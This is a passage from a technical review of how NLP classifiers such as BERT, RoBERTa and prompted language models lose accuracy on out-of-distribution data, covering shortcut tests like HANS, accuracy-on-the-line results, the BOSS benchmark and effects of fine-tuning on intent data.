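The negation tests are the most relevant to benchmark scores. Ribeiro and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews. On the SST-2 validation items that contain negation, BERT scored 91.5% and RoBERTa 93.9%. They then tested both models on sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", which should not be classified as negative. BERT failed on 84.8% of these and RoBERTa on 7.2%, a gap of 78 points, compared with 2.4 points on the benchmark's own examples of negation.

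Some CheckList failures are not evidence of a shortcut. Both classifiers failed over 95% of the tests with sentences such as "This aircraft is not private", whose correct label is "neutral". Their training data, SST-2, has only positive and negative labels, so they never learned to answer "neutral".

### Whether the items are a fair test

A 2019 survey by Belinkov and Glass lists small size and a lack of resemblance to real data among the drawbacks of such tests. HANS is an example of the second. Half of its pairs break the word-overlap rule, compared with 0.07% of MNLI's training examples, and few people write sentences like "The senators paid in the office danced."

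A HANS score therefore isn't an estimate of accuracy in use. Suppose a classifier is right on a share *a* of ordinary inputs and a share *b* of inputs that break the rule, and that the latter make up a share *q* of what users send. Then

accuracy in use = (1 − *q*) · *a* + *q* · *b*

If BERT is 16% accurate on examples where the shortcut fails and 84% accurate on the rest, the failures lower its overall accuracy by about 0.05 points when such examples make up 0.07% of the data, and by 6.8 points when they make up 10%. HANS estimates accuracy where the shortcut fails, for its own kinds of sentence, but does not estimate how common such examples are.

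When test items are chosen because a model fails on them, a low score partly reflects how they were selected, and it doesn't identify the cause of the errors. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), or ANLI, people wrote items intended to fool existing models. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT on MNLI with two methods meant to reduce shortcuts, and both versions scored about 23% on ANLI's first round, below the 33% expected from guessing. RoBERTa trained on ANLI scored 43.3% on the second round, while a version that saw only the hypotheses scored 42.6%. *Adversarial NLI* concluded that the test items were very difficult.

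Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the editing process because items chosen for being ones a particular model gets wrong may mainly reveal that model's quirks. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen also based their templates on a hypothesis about the rule a model might follow, instead of searching for BERT's mistakes.

The main defence of these tests is that they help diagnose how a classifier reaches its answers. BERT gets near-perfect scores on sentences where the word-overlap rule is right and very low scores where it is wrong. Even if sentences that break the rule are rare, these scores identify a type of input on which the classifier can't be trusted, and a developer can then check how often users send it.

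On these tests, a good score is much weaker evidence than a bad one. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", since they can reveal a wrong decision rule but never confirm that a classifier has learned the right one. In Ravuru and Srivastava's results, RoBERTa was less prone than BERT to the shortcut tested by HANS (74.5% against 52.4%), but not to the one tested by CivilComments, where it did worse on the group of comments where each model was weakest (55.7% against 59.0%).

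### Newer models

BERT's 52.4%, from 2026, is barely above the 50% it would score by always answering "entailment". So the same kind of classifier, trained on the same data, still has the weakness that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found in 2019. RoBERTa's higher score shows that better pretraining can help a great deal.

Larger models don't automatically avoid the problem. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a LLaMA and a Qwen model fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI correctly classified 39.2% and 45.1% of the non-entailment pairs in HANS. The paper's training method raised these figures to 47.5% and 50.3%, which is still no better than guessing. Because the training set was so small, these results are weak evidence of how the same models would do after training on all of MNLI.

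*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested models on MNLI after removing all the nouns. A fine-tuned RoBERTa kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy, so it could often predict the right label without the words naming the people and things described. Cues such as negation may explain part of this, but the remaining verbs and adjectives also carry information about the right label. GPT-4o, which was prompted without fine-tuning, lost 28.2 points. About a quarter of that loss came from the model giving the same answer more often, regardless of the item.

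Prompted models can make lopsided errors like BERT's without training on MNLI. *LLMs Struggle with NLI for Perfect Aspect* (2025) tested inferences about tense and aspect in Chinese and Japanese. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model got 92.6% of the Chinese entailment items right, but only 13.5% of the others. GPT-4 scored 80.6% on the Chinese items overall, and Claude 3.5 scored over 10 points higher. The test did not vary word overlap separately, so the Llama result may come from a general preference for answering "entailment".

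Negation still causes errors in much newer models. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compared how eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered prompts with and without negation. The answer changed in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases, depending on the model. The models generated words rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels, so these rates can't be read as error rates for a classifier. They show that reversing a text's meaning with a small edit is still a useful test.

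## Comparisons across many models

A benchmark can help a developer choose a classifier even if accuracy falls on other data, as long as the classifiers that score higher on the benchmark are also more accurate on that data. DCLOOS fell from joint first to last place on CLINC14-COV, which shows that rankings can change between datasets, but that comparison covered only seven methods. Other researchers have compared hundreds or thousands of models by plotting their in-distribution accuracy against their out-of-distribution accuracy.

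### A straight line between two accuracies

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 image models and tested them on data from both the training source and other sources. For many pairs of sources, the results lay close to a line of the form

Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy) = *a* · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + *b*

The *probit transform*, Φ⁻¹, converts a share *s* into the point on a standard bell curve that has *s* of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.87% becomes 3. On this scale, the step from 97.7% to 99.87% is as large as the step from 50% to 84.1%. The transform helps because the 100% limit on accuracy usually bends the relation between two raw accuracies near the top.

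The table gives *R*², the share of the variation in transformed out-of-distribution accuracy that the line accounts for:

| Training images | New test images | Models | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | A replication of its test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A replication of its test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
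| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Most models lost accuracy on the new images, but in the first three rows they stayed in almost the same order. Old methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same CIFAR-10 line as modern neural networks. Training for longer or on more images from the same source moved a model along the line without changing the line's slope or position. Pretraining on other images sometimes changed the line.

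In some tests, in-distribution accuracy was a poor predictor of out-of-distribution accuracy. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from a new hospital. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, the *R*² between accuracy on the original and noisy images was only 0.44.

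### Small differences near the ceiling

Even an exact line would make a saturated benchmark hard to use for prediction. Take an invented line with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1:

| In-distribution accuracy | After the transform | Minus 1 | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.28 | about 61% |
| 98.0% | 2.05 | 1.05 | about 85% |
| 98.45% | 2.16 | 1.16 | about 88% |

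The last row is the CLINC150 record. Its lead of 0.45 points over a score of 98.0% becomes about 2.2 points on the new data (the table's rounding makes it look like 3). On this line, each extra point in distribution corresponds to about 2.2 points out of distribution around 90%, and about 4.7 around 98%. Errors in measuring in-distribution accuracy grow in the same way. The sampling interval for a score of 98% on CLINC150, 97.6% to 98.4%, corresponds to roughly 84% to 87% on the new data.

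Models also scatter around the line, and this scatter matters more when their scores are close together. If the transformed in-distribution accuracies of a large collection of models have a standard deviation of 0.8, and the models typically fall about 0.08 from the line, *R*² is 0.99. The five leading systems on CLINC150 have a standard deviation of only about 0.05 on this scale. For them, the same line with the same scatter would explain about 28% of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy, even if their in-distribution accuracies were known exactly. A developer could still predict that a system with 98% in-distribution accuracy would beat one with 90% out of distribution, but not which of the top five would do best.

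### Why a line might appear

Miller and colleagues proved that probit-transformed in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies fall on a line in a simple mathematical model. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, and the two classes have averages *μ* and −*μ*, with random noise of size *σ* around them. A linear classifier with weights *θ* has an accuracy of Φ(*θ* · *μ* / (*σ*‖*θ*‖)), where Φ is the inverse of the probit transform.

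The new source multiplies *μ* by *α* and the noise by *γ*, and moves the average by a distance *β* in a random direction Δ. Substituting these into the formula gives

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (*α*/*γ*) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (*β*/(*γσ*)) · (*θ* · Δ)/‖*θ*‖

In thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any weights chosen in advance, so the last term is close to zero. All linear classifiers therefore lie near one line with slope *α*/*γ*.

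This argument requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to the classifiers. If a shortcut that some classifiers rely on stops working in the new source, the last term can be large and can vary with how heavily each classifier uses the shortcut. This is consistent with the results for the hundred BERT classifiers, which scored almost the same on MNLI but differed widely on HANS. Miller and colleagues likewise point out that the relation can become highly non-linear if someone who knows the models chooses the shift.

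### Effective robustness and question answering

A model's *effective robustness* is its out-of-distribution accuracy minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its in-distribution accuracy:

effective robustness = accuracy on *Q* − Φ(*a* · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on *P*) + *b*)

On the invented line, a model with 90% on *P* and 70% on *Q* has an effective robustness of about 9 points. A model with 98% on *P* and 85% on *Q* has an effective robustness of about zero, but it is still the better choice for *Q*. Effective robustness is meant to show whether a method changes the relation between the two accuracies, so it isn't enough on its own for choosing a classifier.

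All the evidence for the line in *Accuracy on the Line* comes from images. For text, the largest comparison is in question answering. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) tested over 350 models with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. It used SQuAD as the in-distribution dataset and 15 other question-answering datasets as out-of-distribution tests. It plotted F1 scores on a logit scale, log(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which has nearly the same shape as the probit scale.

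Models fully fine-tuned on SQuAD mostly lay along one trend, regardless of architecture, so their in-distribution scores were a good guide to their average performance on the other datasets. This agrees with the earlier SQuAD replication on Wikipedia. Among fine-tuned versions of BERT and GPT-2, model size had little relation to effective robustness.

Models used without fine-tuning, given either the question alone or a few examples in the prompt, did much better on the other datasets than the trend predicted from their SQuAD scores. On SQuAD, the best fine-tuned model was more than 10 points ahead of the best model with examples in its prompt, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets. A single trend line can therefore fit models built in one way but mislead in comparisons between fine-tuned and prompted models.

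Averaging over 15 datasets also hides differences between them. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with search results, better SQuAD scores brought smaller gains than on most other datasets, and all but the largest prompted models lost their advantage. On DROP, whose questions often require arithmetic, scores rose quickly only after a model passed about 70 on SQuAD. Awadalla and colleagues included only one training run for most fine-tuned models, so some of the scatter may be due to random seeds.

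### When a better score goes with worse accuracy elsewhere

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases where out-of-distribution accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each, with ten random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly all of the ten networks, the classifiers with higher accuracy on the hospitals seen in training tended to have lower accuracy on the unseen hospital.

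The differences in in-distribution accuracy were small, so the researchers also trained 24,000 classifiers with a method that pushes them to rely on different features. These classifiers covered a wider range of accuracies and made the pattern much clearer. Accuracy on the familiar hospitals and on the new one rose together up to a point, after which further gains on the familiar hospitals came with losses on the new one.

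The alarm example can produce the same pattern with a small change. Suppose a classifier that uses only the meaning of a message is right 97% of the time on both *P* and *Q*, while the word "set" still gives the right intent for 98% of *P* and 60% of *Q*. If a classifier follows the word in a random fraction *t* of the cases where the two disagree, its accuracies are

accuracy on *P* = (97 + *t*)%

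accuracy on *Q* = (97 − 37*t*)%

Relying entirely on the word raises the score on *P* by one point and lowers it on *Q* by 37. Anyone who chose the version with the best benchmark score would get the one that performs worst for real users.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed cases where out-of-distribution accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises because of how they selected models. When they kept only the Camelyon17 classifiers that had trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward pattern disappeared and the points formed a nearly vertical line, with similar in-distribution accuracies and very different out-of-distribution ones. They also criticise a 2023 image benchmark whose creators tuned every method for in-distribution accuracy and reported that it did not correlate with out-of-distribution accuracy. All the methods reached 98%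 to 99% in-distribution. A correlation would have been very hard to detect with so little variation, and the top scores on a saturated text benchmark are just as close together.

Some of the evidence for inverse patterns comes from text. Teney and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and found inverse patterns on three natural language inference benchmarks, but a positive relation for question answering, where the shift was milder. In their own tests on five more datasets, they found inverse patterns to some extent on four, including a dataset for classifying scientific papers by field. They propose that mild shifts produce a rising line, larger shifts a vertical or falling line, and extreme shifts low accuracy for every model. They call this ordering informal and say it is difficult to estimate how often inverse patterns occur.

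### How BOSS chose its datasets

*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) looked for these patterns in text with a benchmark suite called BOSS. It covers sentiment analysis, toxic comment detection, natural language inference, question answering and named entity recognition. Each task has one dataset for training and three from other sources for testing.

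The researchers wanted large, varied training sets and test sets that were clearly different from them. For sentiment, they trained on Amazon reviews from 29 product categories. They measured how similar two datasets were with a sentence encoder called SimCSE, by averaging its numbers over each dataset and comparing the averages. They also fine-tuned T5-large, a Google language model, on the Amazon reviews and tested it on every candidate:

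| Dataset | Texts | Accuracy | In BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Product reviews | 90.9% | Training set |
| DSC | Product reviews | 95.6% | No |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 92.7% | No |
| Yelp | Business reviews | 89.3% | No |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 75.2% | Yes |
| SemEval | Tweets | 49.9% | Yes |
| DynaSent | Sentences partly written to fool models | 47.4% | Yes |

BOSS includes at most one dataset from each kind of source, with preference given to those on which the model lost the most accuracy. This makes it a demanding test but a poor way to estimate the typical drop. Average accuracy was 57% on the three chosen datasets and 75% on all six candidates. The two highest scores come from datasets without neutral reviews, which probably makes them easier.

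Some of the drop may also come from differences in labelling rules, since a neutral product review is often mixed or lukewarm, while a neutral tweet may express no opinion.

### The patterns in BOSS

To get a wide range of in-distribution scores, Yuan and colleagues varied the size of the model, the length of training, the number of training examples and the number of parameters they adjusted. Four patterns appeared:

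| Where it appeared | As in-distribution performance rose, out-of-distribution performance |
|---|---|
| Sentiment, names, most toxicity tests | Rose steadily, but more slowly |
| Question answering | Rose slowly at first, then faster |
| Mainly natural language inference | Fell, then rose |
| Toxicity, from Civil Comments to AdvCivil | Fell |

AdvCivil consists of comments from the Civil Comments dataset that a program altered to fool a classifier. Yuan and colleagues suggest that better-trained models relied more on shortcuts that the alterations had removed. They give a similar explanation for natural language inference, where models may first learn shortcuts such as word overlap and only later learn the task itself.

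On ANLI, a natural language inference test that people wrote to fool models, accuracy in the plot falls and then rises, but it stays between roughly 28% and 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Most of these models had learned little from MNLI that helped on ANLI, so their low accuracy matters more than the fall and rise.

In the same study, a small gap between two models on the original benchmark was larger on new datasets, and its size varied widely among them. T5 with 3 billion parameters scored 90.6% on MNLI, 1.2 points above the smaller fine-tuned model's 89.4%. It led by 10 points on ANLI, 8 on a dataset of contracts and 2 on WANLI, which GPT-3 generated from patterns in MNLI.

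### Fine-tuned and prompted models

Yuan and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with language models that received a few examples from the training dataset in their prompts. Results for the three classification tasks were:

| Test set | Fine-tuned small model | text-davinci-003, prompted | GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amazon (in-distribution)** | 90.9% | 84.6% | 87.8% |
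| DynaSent | 47.4% | 74.9% | 77.2% |
| SemEval | 49.9% | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| SST | 75.2% | 77.2% | 75.1% |
| **Civil Comments (in-distribution)** | 88.6% | 78.2% | 60.2% |
| AdvCivil | 50.7% | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Implicit Hate | 62.3% | 62.0% | 54.7% |
| ToxiGen | 65.7% | 77.0% | 76.1% |
| **MNLI (in-distribution)** | 89.4% | 71.2% | 68.1% |
| ANLI | 36.2% | 50.9% | 49.5% |
| ContractNLI | 37.1% | 55.3% | 49.6% |
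| WANLI | 63.3% | 53.3% | 49.5% |

The fine-tuned model came first on all three in-distribution tests. But text-davinci-003 beat it on seven of the nine tests from new sources, and GPT-3.5 Turbo beat it on six. The in-distribution ranking therefore did not hold for most of the new sources, as in Awadalla and colleagues' comparison of fine-tuned and prompted models.

The comparison somewhat favours the prompted models. Yuan and colleagues chose test sets partly because a fine-tuned T5 did badly on them, but did not apply the same criterion to the prompted models. They also warn that the prompted models may have seen some of these public datasets during pretraining. Both OpenAI models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current prompted models.

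### Whether one new test predicts another

If in-distribution accuracy isn't a reliable guide, a developer might test classifiers on one new source and assume that the best one there will also do best on others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, examined this with two families of language models, Meta's OPT and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2. They fine-tuned the models on up to 128 examples from SNLI or MNLI and tested them on seven other datasets. The largest models, trained on 128 SNLI examples, scored as follows, with guessing at 50%:

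| Test set | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT scored 16 points higher than OLMo 2 on SciTail, a set of science questions, but OLMo 2 led by 20 points on PAWS. Someone who tested only on SciTail would have preferred OPT.

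The researchers then followed each model through training. At each checkpoint *t*, they predicted the score on dataset *d* from the in-distribution score and recorded the difference:

*e_t^d* = score on *d* − score predicted from in-distribution performance

This resembles effective robustness, but is measured within one model's training. If doing better than expected on one dataset usually meant doing better than expected on another, the differences for the two datasets would be positively correlated. Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern. For the same pair of datasets, the correlation could be positive for one model and negative for another.

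Part of this inconsistency may be noise, since some models scored barely above chance on several datasets and each setting had only three training runs. The training sets were also tiny compared with the full MNLI. Still, the table shows that the choice of test set can reverse how two models rank.

### Predicting accuracy without new labels

Labelling texts from every new source is expensive, so some researchers try to predict accuracy from unlabelled texts. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) uses how often pairs of models give the same answer. When models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies lie on a line, their rates of agreement often lie on a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. A developer can train several classifiers, measure how often they agree on the old and new texts, and fit a line to those rates. The developer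 then uses that line to predict each classifier's accuracy on the new texts from its accuracy on the old texts, which are the only ones that need labels.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT, OPT and Llama models on MNLI and tested them on SNLI and on MNLI's own set of texts from other genres. All the models lay on the same accuracy line. Two versions of the line-fitting method estimated accuracy on SNLI with average errors of 2.1% and 2.9% of the true accuracy. Using the rate of agreement itself as the estimate gave an error of 2.5%, so fitting a line added little. It helped much more in question answering, where it cut the error on Amazon reviews from 26% to between 4% and 5%.

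The method needs classifiers that make different mistakes. When the researchers used several runs of a single pretrained model, the error on SNLI was at best 11.7% of the true accuracy, or about 9 points if the true accuracy was 80%. The problem would be worse if the classifiers shared a shortcut. Several copies of the alarm classifier that relies only on the word "set" would agree on every message from both sources, so their agreement would not reveal the drop in accuracy.

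Broader tests have been less encouraging. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten prediction methods, including agreement, on 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. Most methods worked well on images with artificial damage, such as noise, but generally failed on natural changes of source. Only two of the datasets contain text, so the result is weaker evidence about text classifiers.

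Another approach is to measure how much the texts differ. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) studied how well detectors of AI-written text work on output from a language model they weren't trained on. For each pair of language models, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the two models' sentences apart. The more often this classifier failed, the better a detector trained on one model's output worked on the other's. The correlation was 0.755, which accounts for about 57% of the variation in the detectors' performance. The measure only compares language models, so it doesn't address the unfamiliar human writing that caused most of the errors in Shen and colleagues' detector.

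### A saturated benchmark whose scores carried over

High scores on a saturated benchmark can also hold up on new material. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. On a corrected version with 39 tasks from computer science, medicine and the social sciences, the best agent scored 100% and five others scored 97.4%.

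Results reported in June 2026 cover 19 further tasks: ten from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. Twelve agents attempted them, all using OpenAI's Codex program with different models or settings. Every agent solved at least 16 of the 19 tasks, and two solved all of them. The average score was 91%, compared with 94% for the same 12 agents on the corrected benchmark. The top five were again too close to separate statistically.

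With only 19 tasks, though, agents can easily tie. The 95% interval for a perfect score runs from 83% to 100%, and even the gap between 16 and 19 solved tasks could be due to chance. Nadgir and colleagues also removed five tasks after examining those that these agents had failed. Removing faulty tasks is reasonable, but looking for faults mainly among failures tends to raise scores.

These systems are also agents that write and run code, not text classifiers. An agent that reproduces a physics paper has had no CORE-Bench training set that could teach it the habits of particular writers or annotators. The results fit Akhtar and colleagues' point that saturation can reflect real mastery, but they are little evidence that a fine-tuned intent classifier scoring 98% on CLINC150 has mastered its task.

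## What changes when the model or its training is changed

The models in large comparisons usually differ in size, pretraining and fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell why some lose less accuracy on new data than others. Experiments that change fewer things at a time give better evidence. In these experiments, pretraining made classifiers much more robust, fine-tuning on intent data helped with intents but hurt other tasks, and a different training objective raised accuracy on the hardest group of texts but lowered average accuracy.

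### Pretraining

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compared BERT, RoBERTa and similar pretrained encoders with older kinds of model. The older neural networks started from word2vec or GloVe, which are ready-made lists of numbers for individual words, and learned to combine the words only from the labelled examples. In one test, the researchers trained each model on IMDb's long film reviews by ordinary viewers and tested it on SST-2's short extracts from professional critics:

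| Model | IMDb (in-distribution) | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 85.9% | 78.3% |
| LSTM (reads words in order), word2vec | 89.9% | 63.7% |
| LSTM, GloVe | 91.3% | 79.9% |
| Convolutional network, word2vec | 91.0% | 83.0% |
| BERT Base | 91.8% | 87.6% |
| RoBERTa | 94.3% | 91.0% |

When trained on IMDb, BERT Base was only 2 points more accurate than the first LSTM on IMDb, but 24 points more accurate on SST-2. The contrast with the convolutional network was smaller. When the models were trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, a convolutional network with GloVe lost slightly less accuracy than BERT Base (3.8 points against 4.4), though BERT Base was still more accurate on both datasets.

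Pretrained models still did worse on out-of-distribution data. On a sentence-similarity task, RoBERTa's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.91 on news headlines to 0.76 on sentence pairs from another news source. Larger models did not have smaller drops, and DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, was sometimes less robust than the original. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't test intent classification, but the BERT classifiers that did badly on taboo paraphrases and on HINT3 were all pretrained, so their performance dropped despite any benefit from pretraining.

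It is unclear why pretraining helps. RoBERTa was trained on more text than BERT and was usually more robust, which suggests that more varied data is useful. But GloVe's training text was roughly 280 times the size of BERT's, so the amount of text can't be the whole explanation.

Pretrained models were also better at recognising unfamiliar texts. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on SST-2 and treated low confidence as a sign that a text came from elsewhere, such as a newsgroup. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the outside texts, the word-count model wrongly flagged 88% of ordinary reviews, RoBERTa 43% and BERT Large 31%. RoBERTa was worse than BERT Large at detecting outside texts, although it was better at classifying reviews from a new source.

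In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) flipped 30% of the training labels in sentiment datasets and left the test labels unchanged. Accuracy fell from 91.4% to 80.4% for BERT Base, from 94.9% to 88.7% for RoBERTa, and from 86.3% to 82.9% for LSTMs. RoBERTa therefore lost more accuracy than the LSTMs but was still more accurate. The paper reports the drop for pretrained models as 94.3% to 80.4%, but the 80.4% is the score of BERT Base alone.

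### Fine-tuning on intent data

Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, studied what fine-tuning on intent data does to a model that can also make other kinds of decision. They used Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, without adding a classification layer. The prompt contains a message and a numbered list of options, and the program reads off how probable the model finds each number as the answer. If option *k* is written as the pieces of text *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, its score is

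*s_k* = Σ_*t* log *p*(*c_t* | prompt, *c*₁ … *c*_{*t*−1})

Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The options are part of the prompt, so the same model can be tested on any list of labels, before and after fine-tuning.

The first training mixture had 95,461 examples. About half were intent examples from CLINC150, MASSIVE and Bitext, a customer-support dataset. The rest were multiple-choice questions about common sense and how a situation continues, although Li and Wagle describe this as training solely on intents. They tested the model on BANKING77, which was not in the mixture, and on JevBench, a set of 231 questions covering many kinds of decision. Only 10% of the JevBench questions are about intents. Seventy-four are yes/no questions, and the answer to 35 of those is "yes".

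| Training data | Examples | BANKING77 | JevBench | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 69.0% | 81.4% | 36 |
| Intent mixture, 100 steps | 3,000 | 74.6% | 77.5% | 55 |
| Intent mixture, full pass | 95,461 | 76.7% | 74.9% | 49 |
| Intents and reasoning | 9,000 | 75.9% | 81.4% | 44 |
| Intents and more reasoning | 30,000 | 74.0% | 77.1% | 43 |
| Intents, reasoning and long texts | 12,000 | 75.2% | 80.1% | 45 |

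The full pass through the intent mixture raised accuracy on BANKING77 by 7.7 points and lowered it on JevBench by 6.5. The model got 23 JevBench questions wrong that it had previously got right, and 8 right that it had previously got wrong, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Its loss on held-out Bitext messages fell from 0.65 to 0.001, so a developer who tracked only that loss would have seen steady improvement.

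The gain on BANKING77 is a case of successful transfer, since the model had learned from other intent datasets with different lists of intents. A model with 0.6 billion parameters gained much more, rising from 22.2% to 64.0%. The JevBench result is mostly about other tasks, so it isn't evidence that the fine-tuned model would do worse on alarm requests from a new source, and it wouldn't matter to a company that only needed to sort banking queries.

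The errors are more relevant because they suggest what the model learned from the training data. Of its 11 new errors on yes/no questions, 10 were on questions whose answer was "no". The average probability it gave to options such as "none of these" fell from 5.6% to 1.0%. A similar drop could make an intent classifier worse at rejecting out-of-scope messages. On hard multiple-choice questions, the model chose answers suggested by misleading keywords more often, and its average confidence in its wrong answers rose from 60% to 73%.

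Li and Wagle offer several explanations. Most of the intent examples could be solved by matching keywords, and every example used one of four fixed instruction templates. There were no yes/no questions, and "none of these" was correct in only 250 examples. These causes are plausible, but Li and Wagle did not test them separately. Testing the effect of the templates, for example, would have required training on the same messages with more varied instructions. The bias towards "yes" was already present after 100 steps, so training for too long can't be its only cause.

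### Mixed data and smaller updates

The second mixture kept 1,000 examples from each intent dataset and added 1,000 from each of six reasoning datasets. Some of these reasoning datasets had a balance of true, false and unknown answers, or often had "none of the above" as the correct answer. JevBench accuracy returned to 81.4%, and most of the gain on BANKING77 remained.

This mixture was also less than a tenth the size of the first, so part of the recovery could come from training less. But the model did worse on JevBench, at 77.5%, after training on only 3,000 examples from the intent mixture. This suggests that the content of the data mattered too, although the difference was only nine questions.

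Increasing the reasoning data to 30,000 examples lowered JevBench accuracy to 77.1% and reduced the number of correct answers on the 37 longest questions from 23 to 17. The training texts had all been short. A mixture that included contracts and long articles brought the number of correct answers on those questions back up to 22.

Li and Wagle also tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters frozen and learns a small correction to each layer. If a layer's weights form a matrix *W*, the adapted layer uses

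*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*) · *BA*

*B* has *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows, so a small *r* limits how far the layer can change. The constant *α* only sets the size of the correction. With *r* = 16, training adjusted 32.5 million parameters, less than 1% of the model's total. On the mixture with long texts, LoRA reached 84.0% on JevBench, compared with 80.1% when all the parameters were adjusted. The two methods scored about the same on BANKING77.

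LoRA's lead over full fine-tuning was statistically significant, but its lead over the original model was not, with 13 questions gained and 7 lost. The LoRA result came from the best of four runs, which differed in how strongly training penalised departures from the original model's predictions. The other three scored 79.2% to 82.7%. Li and Wagle didn't try LoRA on the intent mixture, so it isn't known whether it would have prevented the 6.5-point loss. They call these results exploratory because they trained each configuration only once and used errors on JevBench to guide their choice of new training data.

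### Decision models with no task training

In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) used no task-specific training. They replaced the classifier or other predictor in each of 24 papers published since 2024 with Jev, a decision model that gives a probability for each answer to a yes/no question, a choice between named options or a rating on a scale. Jev's developers trained it on data they haven't published, but Šuppa and Kopčan gave it no labelled examples from the tasks, only a question based on each paper's label definitions. They kept the papers' test data and scoring as far as possible.

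Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets, counting a score up to 0.5 points lower as a match. It did so on all eight test sets where the published method had not been trained on the task's labels, but on only four of the 38 where it had. Two of those four methods had been trained on very few examples (5 or 50 "shots"). Šuppa and Kopčan included many papers that they expected to be hard for Jev, so 12 out of 46 isn't an estimate for text classification in general.

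Two of the test sets use CLINC150. On the first, which has 76 options including one for out-of-scope messages, Jev's macro-F1 was 86.0 and the trained system's was 95.7. The 9.7-point gap is approximate because the original paper's exact selection of messages and F1 formula were not released. On a similar version of BANKING77, the gap was 12.0 points.

In the second CLINC150 result, Jev scored 0, compared with 97 for the trained system, because it rounds its probabilities to two decimals. The original system used conformal prediction, which gives a set of likely intents for each message and is scored by how often the set contains exactly one. The method sets a probability cut-off low enough that the set includes the correct intent for 99% of messages in a separate calibration sample. Jev rounded the correct intent's probability to zero for 1.8% of those messages, so the cut-off had to be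 zero and every set contained every intent. Jev's most probable intent was still correct for 92.6% of messages.

In all these comparisons, the trained systems are tested in-distribution, on data from the same dataset they were trained on. The comparisons therefore measure how much training helps on that dataset, but not how much of the gain would carry over to messages from another source.

### Unstated annotation conventions

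Jev scored below the trained or otherwise specialised method on 34 test sets. Šuppa and Kopčan attribute 18 of these shortfalls mainly to annotation conventions not stated in the label's name. In a dataset of hateful posts, for example, annotators used the label "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups and the supremacy of the writer's own group. The label applies to 150 test posts, but Jev followed its literal meaning and assigned it to only 85.

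The attributions are partly a matter of judgement. A language model drafted all 34, and one of the researchers checked them and changed 7. They report low confidence in the CLINC150 and BANKING77 attributions. Three other companies' decision models also fell short on the test sets in this group. We would expect this if the question lacked the necessary information, but also if these models shared some other weakness.

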